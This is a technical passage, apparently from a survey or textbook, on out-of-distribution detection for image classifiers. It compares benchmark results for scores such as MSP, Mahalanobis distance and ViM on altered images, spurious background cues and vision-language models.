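Holding classes out of one dataset keeps the appearance of the images constant. In use, however, a detector also receives images of known classes in fog, through a different lens or as drawings. A detector meant to flag new classes should accept these images, but detectors based on feature distances tend to flag them.

### One distance for two kinds of change

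In the three-feature network used earlier, the image at (1, 0, 0.8) differs from class 1 only by a strong component along the third axis. It could show a new class with one unfamiliar trait or, if the third feature responds to paper texture, a charcoal drawing of class 1. Its Mahalanobis distance is the same either way. The direction of the offset doesn't help, because the training photographs include no drawings or new classes from which to learn which of the two the third axis indicates.

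A test can separate the effects of changed appearance and new classes by requiring the detector to accept altered images of known classes and flag unaltered images of new classes. A score that responds only to class gets an AUROC of 100%, and one that responds only to appearance gets 0%.

Yang and colleagues ran this test in 2023 with ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same source as ImageNet's. They tried nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The altered images came from ImageNet-C (photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions), ImageNet-R (renditions of 200 known classes, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos) and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average AUROC. The known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and altered images in the last three, which compare them with ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine is the largest cosine between the features and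 a class's weights. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH-B sets most features to zero and the rest to a common value.

| Score | OpenImage-O new | ImageNet-OOD new | Corrupted known | Renditions of known | Sketches of known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
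| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection, ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points. On ImageNet-OOD that lead disappears, and no score beats MSP by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues found that, among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures and ASH-B pictures with text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both than ImageNet-OOD. The two sets also contain different classes, so appearance may not fully explain why ViM's lead disappears.

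When the known images are renditions, all nine scores fall below 50%. The detector therefore usually rates a cartoon of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new one.

The networks misclassify many renditions, so some of the low scores could be useful warnings. But the detectors also reject renditions that the networks label correctly. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, MSP rejects 18% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 42% of the correctly classified renditions. ViM rejects 22% of these photographs and 69% of these renditions, and nearest-neighbour distance rejects 58% and 83%. The rates are even higher for correctly classified corrupted photographs, at 54% for MSP and 85% for ViM.

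#### Matching the images for similarity

Renditions might simply be further from the training images than ImageNet-OOD photographs are. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its closest ImageNet image in the features of an independent network, which had learned without labels from a different photo collection. They divided each of the two datasets into 100 groups of images at similar distances, computed the AUROC of each group against ordinary ImageNet photographs, and fitted a line to each dataset:

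$$\text{AUROC}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{distance}$$

For the energy score, the 95% interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The two intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but overlapped for MSP. So at equal distance, the newer scores flag a changed style more readily than a new class. The size of the gap is less certain than these intervals suggest, because $\alpha$ is the value at a distance of zero, where there are no images, and the result depends on how the independent network measures similarity.

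Zooming in on a photograph can make detectors score it as less familiar even when the classifier still recognizes the object. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognizes an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all score the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the network still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but it scored as more familiar than only 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images by MSP, 83.7% by energy, 61.6% by ViM and 61.4% by ReAct. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

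### Scores on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues argue that a detector running on a network with random weights should score about 50% on any test set, because the network has learned nothing about any class. They tried seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s, using renditions, ImageNet-OOD and the most severe blur and noise corruptions.

The detectors scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD images, but they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Untrained Wide ResNets gave the same pattern, as did untrained DenseNets with every detector except ViM.

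Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. Mahalanobis distance, for example, uses class means and a covariance fitted on ImageNet images, so it has a reference for what is normal even if the network is untrained. Random filters still respond to contrast and fine detail, which blur removes and noise adds. But the experiment shows that a detector can get a good AUROC on a test set even when its network hasn't learned to tell the classes apart.

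The untrained networks tended to rate renditions as familiar, whereas the trained ones flagged them as unfamiliar. Sensitivity to artistic style must therefore come at least partly from what the network learns from photographs.

### Should a detector flag new classes or wrong predictions?

These results count as errors only if the detector should accept altered images of known classes, and researchers disagree about whether it should. In new-class detection, the detector should accept every image of a known class and flag everything else. In failure detection, it should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly.

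| Image | New-class detection | Failure detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known class, correct label | accept | accept |
| Known class, wrong label | accept | flag |
| New class | flag | flag |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues for failure detection as the standard, which suits someone who needs to avoid acting on wrong predictions. New-class detection is more useful for finding new categories and collecting training data for them.

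The ranking of the scores depends on whether the task is new-class detection or failure detection. With ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) on new-class detection, 80.5% to 79.8%, but MSP is better on failure detection, 86.9% to 84.1%. MSP also ranks first on failure detection in the other four comparisons. With renditions of known classes, for example, it gets 76.1%, compared with 67.1% for ViM and 52.7% for nearest-neighbour distance.

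Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing three groups of images in pairs. The group named first in each column should look more familiar.

| Score | Correctly labelled known against new | Mislabelled known against new | Correctly labelled against mislabelled known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

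The AUROC for new-class detection is an average of the first two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. The maximum logit does slightly worse than MSP in the first column and much better in the second, so its overall advantage comes entirely from accepting more of the known images that the classifier gets wrong.

For failure detection, the AUROC is an average of the first and third columns. If $q$ is the share of new-class images among all the images to be flagged, then

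$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}}=q\,A_{\text{correct, new}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{correct, wrong}}$$

A classifier with 77% accuracy mislabels 11,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Together with the 31,807 ImageNet-OOD images, this makes $q$ about 0.73. The formula then gives 86.8% for MSP and 84.0% for the maximum logit, almost exactly the measured values. MSP scores higher in both columns, so it would score higher for any mix of new classes and mistakes.

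For example, the husky from the first section fits two known breeds equally well. A high maximum logit is the right score for it in new-class detection, while its low MSP is right for failure detection because the classifier has about an even chance of choosing the wrong breed. Distance to the nearest class mean can behave like the maximum logit here, since an image between two neighbouring class means may be close to both.

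#### Correct labels for the wrong reason

Failure detection has its own weakness, which Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) demonstrate in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images with these additions. The possible diagnoses stayed the same. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-18. Mahalanobis distance here uses an early layer, where such additions are easiest to detect.

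| Score | Rulers, detecting the addition | Rulers, detecting wrong diagnoses | Annotations, detecting the addition | Annotations, detecting wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

Anthony and Kamnitsas then covered each ruler or annotation with a patch from elsewhere in the same image and ran the classifier again. Some images were diagnosed correctly only while the ruler or annotation was visible. These images made up a larger share of those MSP accepted than of the original test set. Failure detection counts accepting them as a success, although the same cue could produce a wrong diagnosis in another patient. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance and then by MSP left predictions that were more accurate and less affected by rulers and annotations, but it rejected more images.

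#### The goal is still unsettled

*OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual shift in the field from detecting unseen classes to detecting failures. Other recent work has a third goal, flagging altered images whether or not the classifier gets them right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the inputs its detector should catch. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), ViM, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance distinguish renditions from ordinary ImageNet photographs with AUROCs of 85% to 87%. These scores are good if the goal is to catch changes in style but bad if it is to find new classes, so an AUROC for "OOD detection" on ImageNet-R means little until the reader knows which images the detector was meant to flag.

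### Full-spectrum evaluation

Full-spectrum evaluation adds altered known-class images to the ordinary ones and requires the detector to accept both. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed it after finding that earlier detectors were nearly perfect on a classic benchmark whose known classes were handwritten digits, but did poorly when the known images included altered ones. A score designed to measure changes in appearance, using only statistics from the network's early layers, was also nearly perfect on the classic benchmark, so that benchmark hardly tested whether a detector could recognize a new class.

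Zhang and colleagues built the ImageNet version that many later papers use. They add ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected set of ordinary photographs) to the images that count as known. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that a classifier's ability to handle blur is wasted if the detector rejects the image.

For most detectors, AUROC on the near test sets dropped by more than 10 points. MSP on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Since AUROC is an average over known images, one can estimate the result for the added images alone. There are about 50,000 of them, alongside 45,000 ordinary ones, so their AUROC must be about

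$$\frac{95\times60.8-45\times76.0}{50}\approx 47\%$$

The added images therefore look slightly less familiar on average than the new classes. The full-spectrum figure of 60.8% does not show this, and would change if the benchmark included fewer renditions.

MOS, which trains the classifier with classes sorted into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The same calculation gives it about 60% on the added images. Training on more varied images also helped. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised MSP from 60.8% to 63.1% and SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

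### When the new classes are altered too

The full-spectrum tests above leave the new images unaltered, although fog affects new classes as much as known ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) alters both known and new images. It first creates ImageNet-X by dividing ImageNet's thousand classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, splitting closely related classes between the two halves. For example, the Dalmatian is a known class and the Great Pyrenees is a new one. ImageNet-FS-X then adds the corresponding images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to both halves.

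The design gives a more sensible score to a detector that responds only to appearance. Suppose half the known images are altered and none of the new ones are. Such a detector scores 50% when comparing new images with unaltered known images and 0% when comparing them with altered ones, for an AUROC of 25%. If half the new images are altered too, its errors on altered known images cancel against its chance successes on altered new ones, and the AUROC is 50%, as it should be for a detector with no information about the class.

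Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP, and all nine scored lower on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best detector, NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what the known classes are not, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both datasets (rank correlation 0.90). Either the altered images show their class less clearly, or the scores vary so much with appearance that this variation obscures the difference between classes. Separate results for each kind of alteration would help distinguish these explanations.

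#### Newer feature scores on corrupted images

Feature scores can fail badly even when images from the training classes and the new classes have the same corruption. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 severe corruptions to ImageNet and to five sets of new images. The table gives average AUROC on a RegNet, a convolutional network.

| Score | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
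| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |

An AUROC of 26% means that corrupted new images usually look more familiar to the detector than corrupted known ones. A shift along a single direction could produce this. Suppose known images are centred on 0 and new ones on 4, and the corruption moves everything by −3. The two groups are still 4 units apart, but the known images are now centred 3 units from the training mean and the new ones only 1, so distance from that mean ranks them the wrong way round.

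Lee and colleagues found that known and new images remained separable after corruption, but along a direction that changed with the corruption. Their detector, DART, is designed to track this direction. It first uses MSP to divide a batch of test images into probable known and probable new ones. It then averages the features of each group, relabels the next batch by distance to the two averages, and updates the averages as more batches arrive. This raised AUROC on corrupted images to 89.1%.

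On ImageNet-O, the hardest of the five sets, DART reached only 66.6%, compared with 62.2% for MSP. The other sets are collections of scenes, plants and textures, so DART may partly be learning what distinguishes one collection from another, as the oracle did. On an uncorrupted stream that mixed all five kinds of new image, DART's AUROC was 68.1% with a ResNet-50. DART also needs batches that contain both known and new images, although Lee and colleagues report that it can work with 1% new images after careful initialization.

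Among scores that need no such stream, Mahalanobis++ clearly improves on the plain distance. It still does worse than MSP on the corrupted ImageNet images, but on two transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 it did better than MSP under corruption, with 66.3% against 57.0% and 69.8% against 63.4%. Normalizing the features therefore reduces the problem but does not reliably solve it.

### Vision-language models

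Large vision-language models do much better. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, repeated the test of altered known classes against ImageNet-OOD with a large CLIP model. MCM is the equivalent of MSP for CLIP. It compares the image with the names of the known classes, converts the similarities into probabilities and takes the highest. The other two scores also use names of things outside the known classes:

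$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{z\in\text{known}}e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}{\sum_{z\in\text{known}}e^{h\cdot z/\tau}+\sum_{z\in\text{other}}e^{h\cdot z/\tau}}$$

Here $h$ is the image's embedding, each $z$ is the embedding of a name, and $\tau$ is a constant. NegLabel takes the known names from the class list, while ClusterMine finds them by clustering the training images and matching the clusters to dictionary words. The table's first column repeats Yang and colleagues' results for MSP.

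| Known images | MSP, 13 convolutional networks | MCM, CLIP | NegLabel, CLIP | ClusterMine, CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 79.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Renditions | 48.0% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Sketches | 46.4% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Much of the improvement comes from using CLIP, since MCM beats MSP by 31 points on renditions with essentially the same kind of score. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably included many drawings of known objects. The extra names help further, perhaps because they make confusion between known classes harmless. If a rough sketch could be any of five terrier breeds, each gets a probability of about 0.2, so MCM is low, but $S$ adds the five together and stays close to 1.

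The test favours the two scores that use extra names. ImageNet-OOD's classes and the lists of extra names both come from WordNet, so the lists probably include many of the new classes. A new object with no suitable name in the lists could be harder to detect. Even when the known-class images were ordinary photographs, ClusterMine's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 38%.

On the same model, Mahalanobis distance to the class means scored 90.7% on ImageNet-OOD with ordinary photographs, slightly above MCM, compared with 64.8% on the convolutional networks. Adaloglou and colleagues' comparison on altered images covers only the scores that use class names, so it doesn't show whether better features also make distances less sensitive to appearance.

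The advantage of vision-language models may not extend to specialized images. Noda and colleagues also tested smaller CLIP-based detectors on satellite photographs of 31 known and 31 new types of building or land use. Some of the photographs were taken in different years from the training set. The best AUROC was 56.4%. Classification accuracy was also poor, at about 40% or less, so CLIP's features may not represent these categories well. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 78.7%, but NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-FS-X, reached only 57.6%.

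## Testing with inputs that share only the background or another incidental cue

A spurious OOD input shows the usual surroundings of a known class without the object, unlike an altered image of that class, which keeps the object but changes its appearance. For example, the waterbird classifier from the first section may label a photograph of an empty lake "waterbird". A detector should flag this photograph, but many accept it.

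### Definition

Ming and colleagues model an image $x$ as a combination of two kinds of features:

$$x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}},\,z_e)$$

Here $z_{\text{inv}}$ holds the invariant (class-defining) features, $z_e$ holds the environmental ones, and $\tau$ turns both into pixels. In a spurious OOD input, $z_e$ is familiar from training but $z_{\text{inv}}$ belongs to no known class. In an ordinary OOD input, both are unfamiliar.

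The cue can also be a trait of the subject, such as gender. Ming and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the training set, 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, and 82.9% of the others were women. The spurious inputs were photographs of bald men, which show the cue (a male face) but no hair to classify. This case is less clear-cut than the lake example, because a bald man could arguably belong in the "not grey" class.

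### Building the test

1. Choose a cue that isn't part of any class's definition, and record which cue each training image shows. The Waterbirds dataset makes this easy because it pastes birds from CUB-200 onto land and water scenes from Places.
2. Choose the correlation $r$, the share of each class's training images that show its usual cue:
$$r=P(\text{water}\mid\text{waterbird})=P(\text{land}\mid\text{landbird})$$
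With 1,000 waterbirds and $r=0.9$, 900 are on water and 100 on land. At $r=0.5$, the background carries no information about the label.
3. Train the same network at several values of $r$, with the same number of images per class, and repeat each run.
4. Collect new images that show the cue without a known object, and others that show neither. Inspect them all, because a lake with a duck on it belongs to a known class.
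5. Use the same known test images at every $r$, including rare combinations such as waterbirds on land, since the threshold depends on them.
6. Report FPR95 separately for the two kinds of new image, and count how often the classifier gives a cue-only image the label that usually goes with the cue.

With real photographs, lowering $r$ means leaving images out. Ming and colleagues reduced it from about 0.8 to 0.7 on CelebA, but stopped there because a lower value would have left too few images for stable training.

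### Stronger correlation, worse detection

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds and scored images with the energy score. The spurious inputs were land and water scenes. The last column averages three ordinary test sets, two of scenes and one of house numbers.

| Correlation in training | FPR95, spurious | FPR95, ordinary new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
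| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |

Spurious inputs are harder to detect than ordinary ones at every correlation level. But as the correlation strengthens, the error on ordinary inputs rises by 32 points, more than twice the rise for spurious inputs, so the correlation damages detection in general. The correlation also can't be the only reason empty scenes are hard to detect, because the detector accepts about 60% of them even when the background doesn't predict the label.

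The rise on spurious inputs is uncertain because each figure averages four runs with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points, about as large as the rise. A test with coloured digits gives clearer evidence. The known classes were 0 and 1, each with two usual background colours, and the spurious inputs were other digits on the same colours. FPR95 rose from 5.4% when colour and digit were unrelated to 30.5% when 90% of the digits had one of their usual colours.

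The classifiers' labels show that they use these cues. On average, the bird classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. The CelebA classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair.

Feature-based scores do far better than output scores on ordinary new inputs, but they help much less on inputs that share only the background or another incidental cue with the training data. The table gives FPR95 at a correlation of 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

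| Score | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, ordinary | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 74.68% | 47.53% | 83.70% | 22.60% |
| Energy | 74.22% | 37.35% | 71.28% | 13.94% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35% | 0.80% | 78.75% | 2.33% |
| GRAM | 58.25% | 0.65% | 81.21% | 3.11% |

Mahalanobis distance accepts more than two-thirds of the empty landscapes, but it would seem almost perfect if tested only on house numbers and unrelated scenes.

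### Why a classifier can be confident about an empty lake

Ming and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model. There are two equally common classes, waterbirds ($y=1$) and landbirds ($y=-1$), and both kinds of features follow normal distributions whose means change sign with the class:

$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\,\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\,\sigma_e^2I)$$

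The training data come from several environments, which differ in $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ but share $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$. Requiring a classifier's weights to be optimal in every environment might therefore stop it from using the background.

In this model, this requirement isn't enough. Suppose some direction $p$ among the environmental features gives $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ the same value $\beta$ in every environment. A classifier can then use the background signal $p\cdot z_e$ with the same optimal weight everywhere. Finding $p$ means solving one linear equation per environment, so a solution exists if the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent and there are no more environments than environmental features. The resulting classifier can also make fewer errors than one that uses only the class-defining features, so training may favour it.

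Now take a new image whose object has nothing in common with either class, so that its features are perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The object drops out of the prediction, leaving

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\,p\cdot z_e}}$$

A strong enough background signal can push this probability as close to 1 as one likes.

For example, suppose there is one object feature with a mean of ±1 and one background feature with a mean of ±2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then $\beta=2$, and the log-odds of "waterbird" are twice the object feature plus four times the background feature. An empty lake at (0, 2) has log-odds of 8, so the classifier labels it a waterbird with 99.97% confidence. A real waterbird on land, at (1, −2), has log-odds of −6, so the classifier labels it a landbird with 99.8% confidence. MSP therefore ranks the empty lake as more familiar than the bird.

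The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. It also concerns only the classifier's confidence. A feature-based score could still detect that the lake's object feature is 0 when known birds average 1 or −1, though in this example the difference is only one standard deviation.

### How this differs from a similar new species

A fine-grained new class contains an object that resembles a known one, while a spurious input can lack any such object. In the example, a new duck species might be at (0.9, 2), with log-odds of 9.8 compared with 10 for an average known waterbird on water. If the classifier ignored the background completely, the lake's log-odds would fall to 0, a probability of 50%, and MSP would flag it. The new duck would still look familiar, because its log-odds would be 1.8 compared with 2 for the known bird.

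An input can also present both problems, as when the new duck is on a familiar kind of lake. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) built such a test from photographs of 26 kinds of animal on eight kinds of background. They held out two kinds of animal at a time, so a new cat might appear on grass, as the known dogs, foxes and wolves do. The table compares AUROC on this test and on empty Waterbirds scenes, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with no further training of its features.

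| Score | Empty scenes, Waterbirds | Held-out animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 98.6% | 79.7% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance improves detection of the held-out animals but makes detection of the empty scenes much worse. A likely reason is that it cancels the feature directions that all known classes share. Every known image in Waterbirds contains a bird, so the canceled directions include those that would reveal a missing bird. The number of known classes also differs between the tests (24 for the animals and 2 for Waterbirds), which may partly explain the opposite results.

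### Splitting the class means

Zohrabi and colleagues' own detector, SPROD, corrects the class means for the cue. If 90% of waterbirds are on water, their average background feature in the example is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The class mean is therefore close to the lake and far from the waterbirds on land. SPROD replaces it with several means:

1. Divide every feature vector by its length and compute the class means.
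2. Assign each training image to the nearest class mean. Within each class, put the correctly assigned images in one group and the others in groups according to the class they were mistaken for. Waterbirds on land will mostly be in the group mistaken for landbirds.
3. Compute a mean for each group, move each image to the nearest group mean of its own class, and recompute the means once.
4. Score a test image by its distance to the nearest group mean.

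This needs no labels for the cue. The table shows the idea applied to the example, without the normalization and assuming that the groups separate perfectly.

| Image | Features | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to nearest group mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty lake | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| New duck on water | (0.9, 2) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

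After the split, the rare known birds score lower than the lake, so a threshold can accept the birds and flag the lake. The new duck is still close to a known group.

SPROD had an average AUROC of 85.0% over five tests, compared with 80.3% for nearest-neighbour distance. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a neighbouring object correlate with the type of car, SPROD scored 97.4% and nearest-neighbour distance scored 91.1%. On the held-out animals, SPROD scored 82.1%, almost the same as relative Mahalanobis distance, and accepted 70% of the new images at the usual threshold.

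### Reducing reliance on the cue during training

Ming and colleagues tried five training methods intended to make a classifier work equally well across environments. On Waterbirds, the best of them lowered FPR95 from 74.22% to 70.79%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that these methods failed partly because each environment contained only one background. A method that balances performance between water images and land images leaves the link between background and label intact. They break this link by giving each training image a weight of

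$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ the cue. With equally common classes and $r=0.9$, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and one on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a class of 1,000, the 900 birds on water and the 100 on land then each count as 500, and the background no longer predicts the label.

On Waterbirds with $r=0.7$, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.14% to 86.86%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. At high correlations, reweighting also depends on very few images. In Zohrabi and colleagues' version of Waterbirds with $r=0.9$, the smallest combination of bird and background has 111 of the 4,795 training images.

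Reweighting changes what the classifier uses for its prediction, but the features may still encode the background, which can hide a missing object from a distance score. For Mahalanobis distance, Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty on the mutual information between the cue and the features and label together:

$$L=L_{\text{weighted}}+\lambda\,I\big(z;\,h(x),y\big)$$

The penalty is calculated on the reweighted data because, on the original data, removing everything that predicts water would also remove much of what predicts a waterbird. The penalty improved detection on Waterbirds but not on the coloured digits, and the CelebA results at $r=0.9$ varied too much to judge. It also takes a lot of compute, because a second model has to estimate the mutual information after every training step.

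Both methods require knowing the cue in advance, though not necessarily labelling it. For centred objects, the outer border of the image can stand in for the background. A classifier given only the border then estimates $P(y\mid z)$, and this worked about as well on Waterbirds as using the true background labels.

Zhang and Ranganath didn't test new classes that resemble the training classes. Reweighting should help detect those only if the network has been relying on the background instead of the object. Reweighting doesn't require the network to learn finer differences between birds.

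### Making outliers from the training images

Outlier exposure needs suitable examples from outside the known classes. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes them by damaging the object in each training image while keeping its surroundings:

1. Calculate the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel value.
2. Where the cue is strong, keep only the largest gradients, $G_{\text{inv}}$, on the assumption that they lie on the object.
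3. Add a large multiple of them to the image, $x'=x+\alpha\,G_{\text{inv}}$.
4. Train the network to classify $x$ correctly and to give every class the same probability on $x'$.

The network also standardizes each feature vector to a fixed mean and spread, which limits its length and is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Adding the gradient destroys the object but tends to raise the correct class's logit, so the network has to learn to give low confidence to a difficult example. Subtracting the gradient also destroys the object, but it lowers the logit, which makes the example easier. On cars, FPR95 was 40.8% with addition and 60.2% with subtraction.

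Step 2 could fail if the network recognizes waterbirds by the water. The largest gradients may then lie on the water, and the method would damage the cue instead of the bird. The Waterbirds results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to make the method fail. The table gives FPR95 on two tests with spurious cues and two fine-grained tests. In the fine-grained tests, the new inputs are held-out aircraft or car classes.

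| Training and score | Waterbirds | CelebA | Aircraft | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, MSP | 60.4% | 56.0% | 63.8% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 93.6% | 90.9% | 77.4% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary, ViM | 39.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| Synthetic outliers | 11.4% | 42.6% | 47.9% | 40.8% |

The synthetic outliers improve on MSP in all four tests and hardly change accuracy on the known classes. Their results are less consistent against the best of the more than 30 other methods. On Waterbirds, the lowest FPR95 among those methods was 31.7%, about 20 points worse than with the synthetic outliers. On aircraft, it was 50.8%, which differs from the synthetic outliers' result by less than the variation between runs. On cars, it was 42.0%, from a method that uses extra images. The synthetic outliers help with fine-grained classes, but most of their advantage over existing methods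 is on Waterbirds.

### Features from broader pretraining

Published results for Mahalanobis distance on empty Waterbirds scenes differ greatly. One of the studies, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), used CLIP's image features.

| Study | Features | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regmi | ResNet-18, trained on the birds | 93.6% |
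| Ming and colleagues | ResNet-18, trained on the birds, several layers | 69.4% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | ResNet-50, pretrained only | 49.2% |
| Ming, Cai and colleagues | CLIP, pretrained only | 2.2% |

The studies differ in other ways too, but Zohrabi and colleagues compared the same networks before and after training on Waterbirds. The training generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. This makes sense because a network can tell waterbirds from landbirds without representing whether a bird is present. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species among many other objects, so pretraining on it should encourage a network to represent what distinguishes birds from other things.

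Pretraining helps only if it included the relevant object. SPROD's AUROC on bald men was between 61% and 67% across seven pretrained networks, from ResNet-18 to Swin-B. Regmi's network, which unlike these was trained on the portraits, reached 86.5%.

Ming, Cai and colleagues also tested CLIP on similar new classes. ImageNet-10 has ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has twenty classes related to those in ImageNet-10, such as wolves instead of dogs. Their score, MCM, needs no training on the known images, but MSP as used here does. The table shows FPR95.

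| Score with CLIP | Empty scenes, Waterbirds | ImageNet-10 known, ImageNet-20 new | ImageNet-20 known, ImageNet-10 new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 39.6% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.2% | 78.3% | 43.0% |
| MCM | 5.9% | 5.0% | 12.9% |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on empty scenes and by far the worst on similar classes, even with the same image encoder. MCM does well on all three tests, but a wolf is much easier to tell from a dog than one bird species is from another. Even the best CLIP model was below the median on the hardest classes in Galil and colleagues' test.

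## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

A detector can beat MSP, the simplest score, on average and still do worse on near classes. On the ResNet-50 that Kim and Yoon tested, ViM averages 84.3% AUROC over five test sets and MSP averages 81.6%. ViM's lead comes entirely from the three far sets, where it averages 92.6% and MSP 85.3%. On the two near sets, ViM averages 71.8% and MSP 76.1%. On this model, someone who expects near classes would do better with MSP, which needs only the classifier's output.

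### A procedure for near classes

1. Hold out several classes that closely resemble others in the training set, and retrain the classifier without them. Use some of the held-out classes to choose a score and the rest to measure it. Collect a separate set of far inputs.
2. Compute the simple output scores: MSP, the maximum logit and GEN, which is described below.
3. Add a feature score that suits the network. Keep it only if it lowers the error on the near classes at the threshold you expect to use.
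4. Report near and far results separately, and list the near results by class.
5. If every score misses the same classes, fit an oracle to find out whether the features contain the difference.
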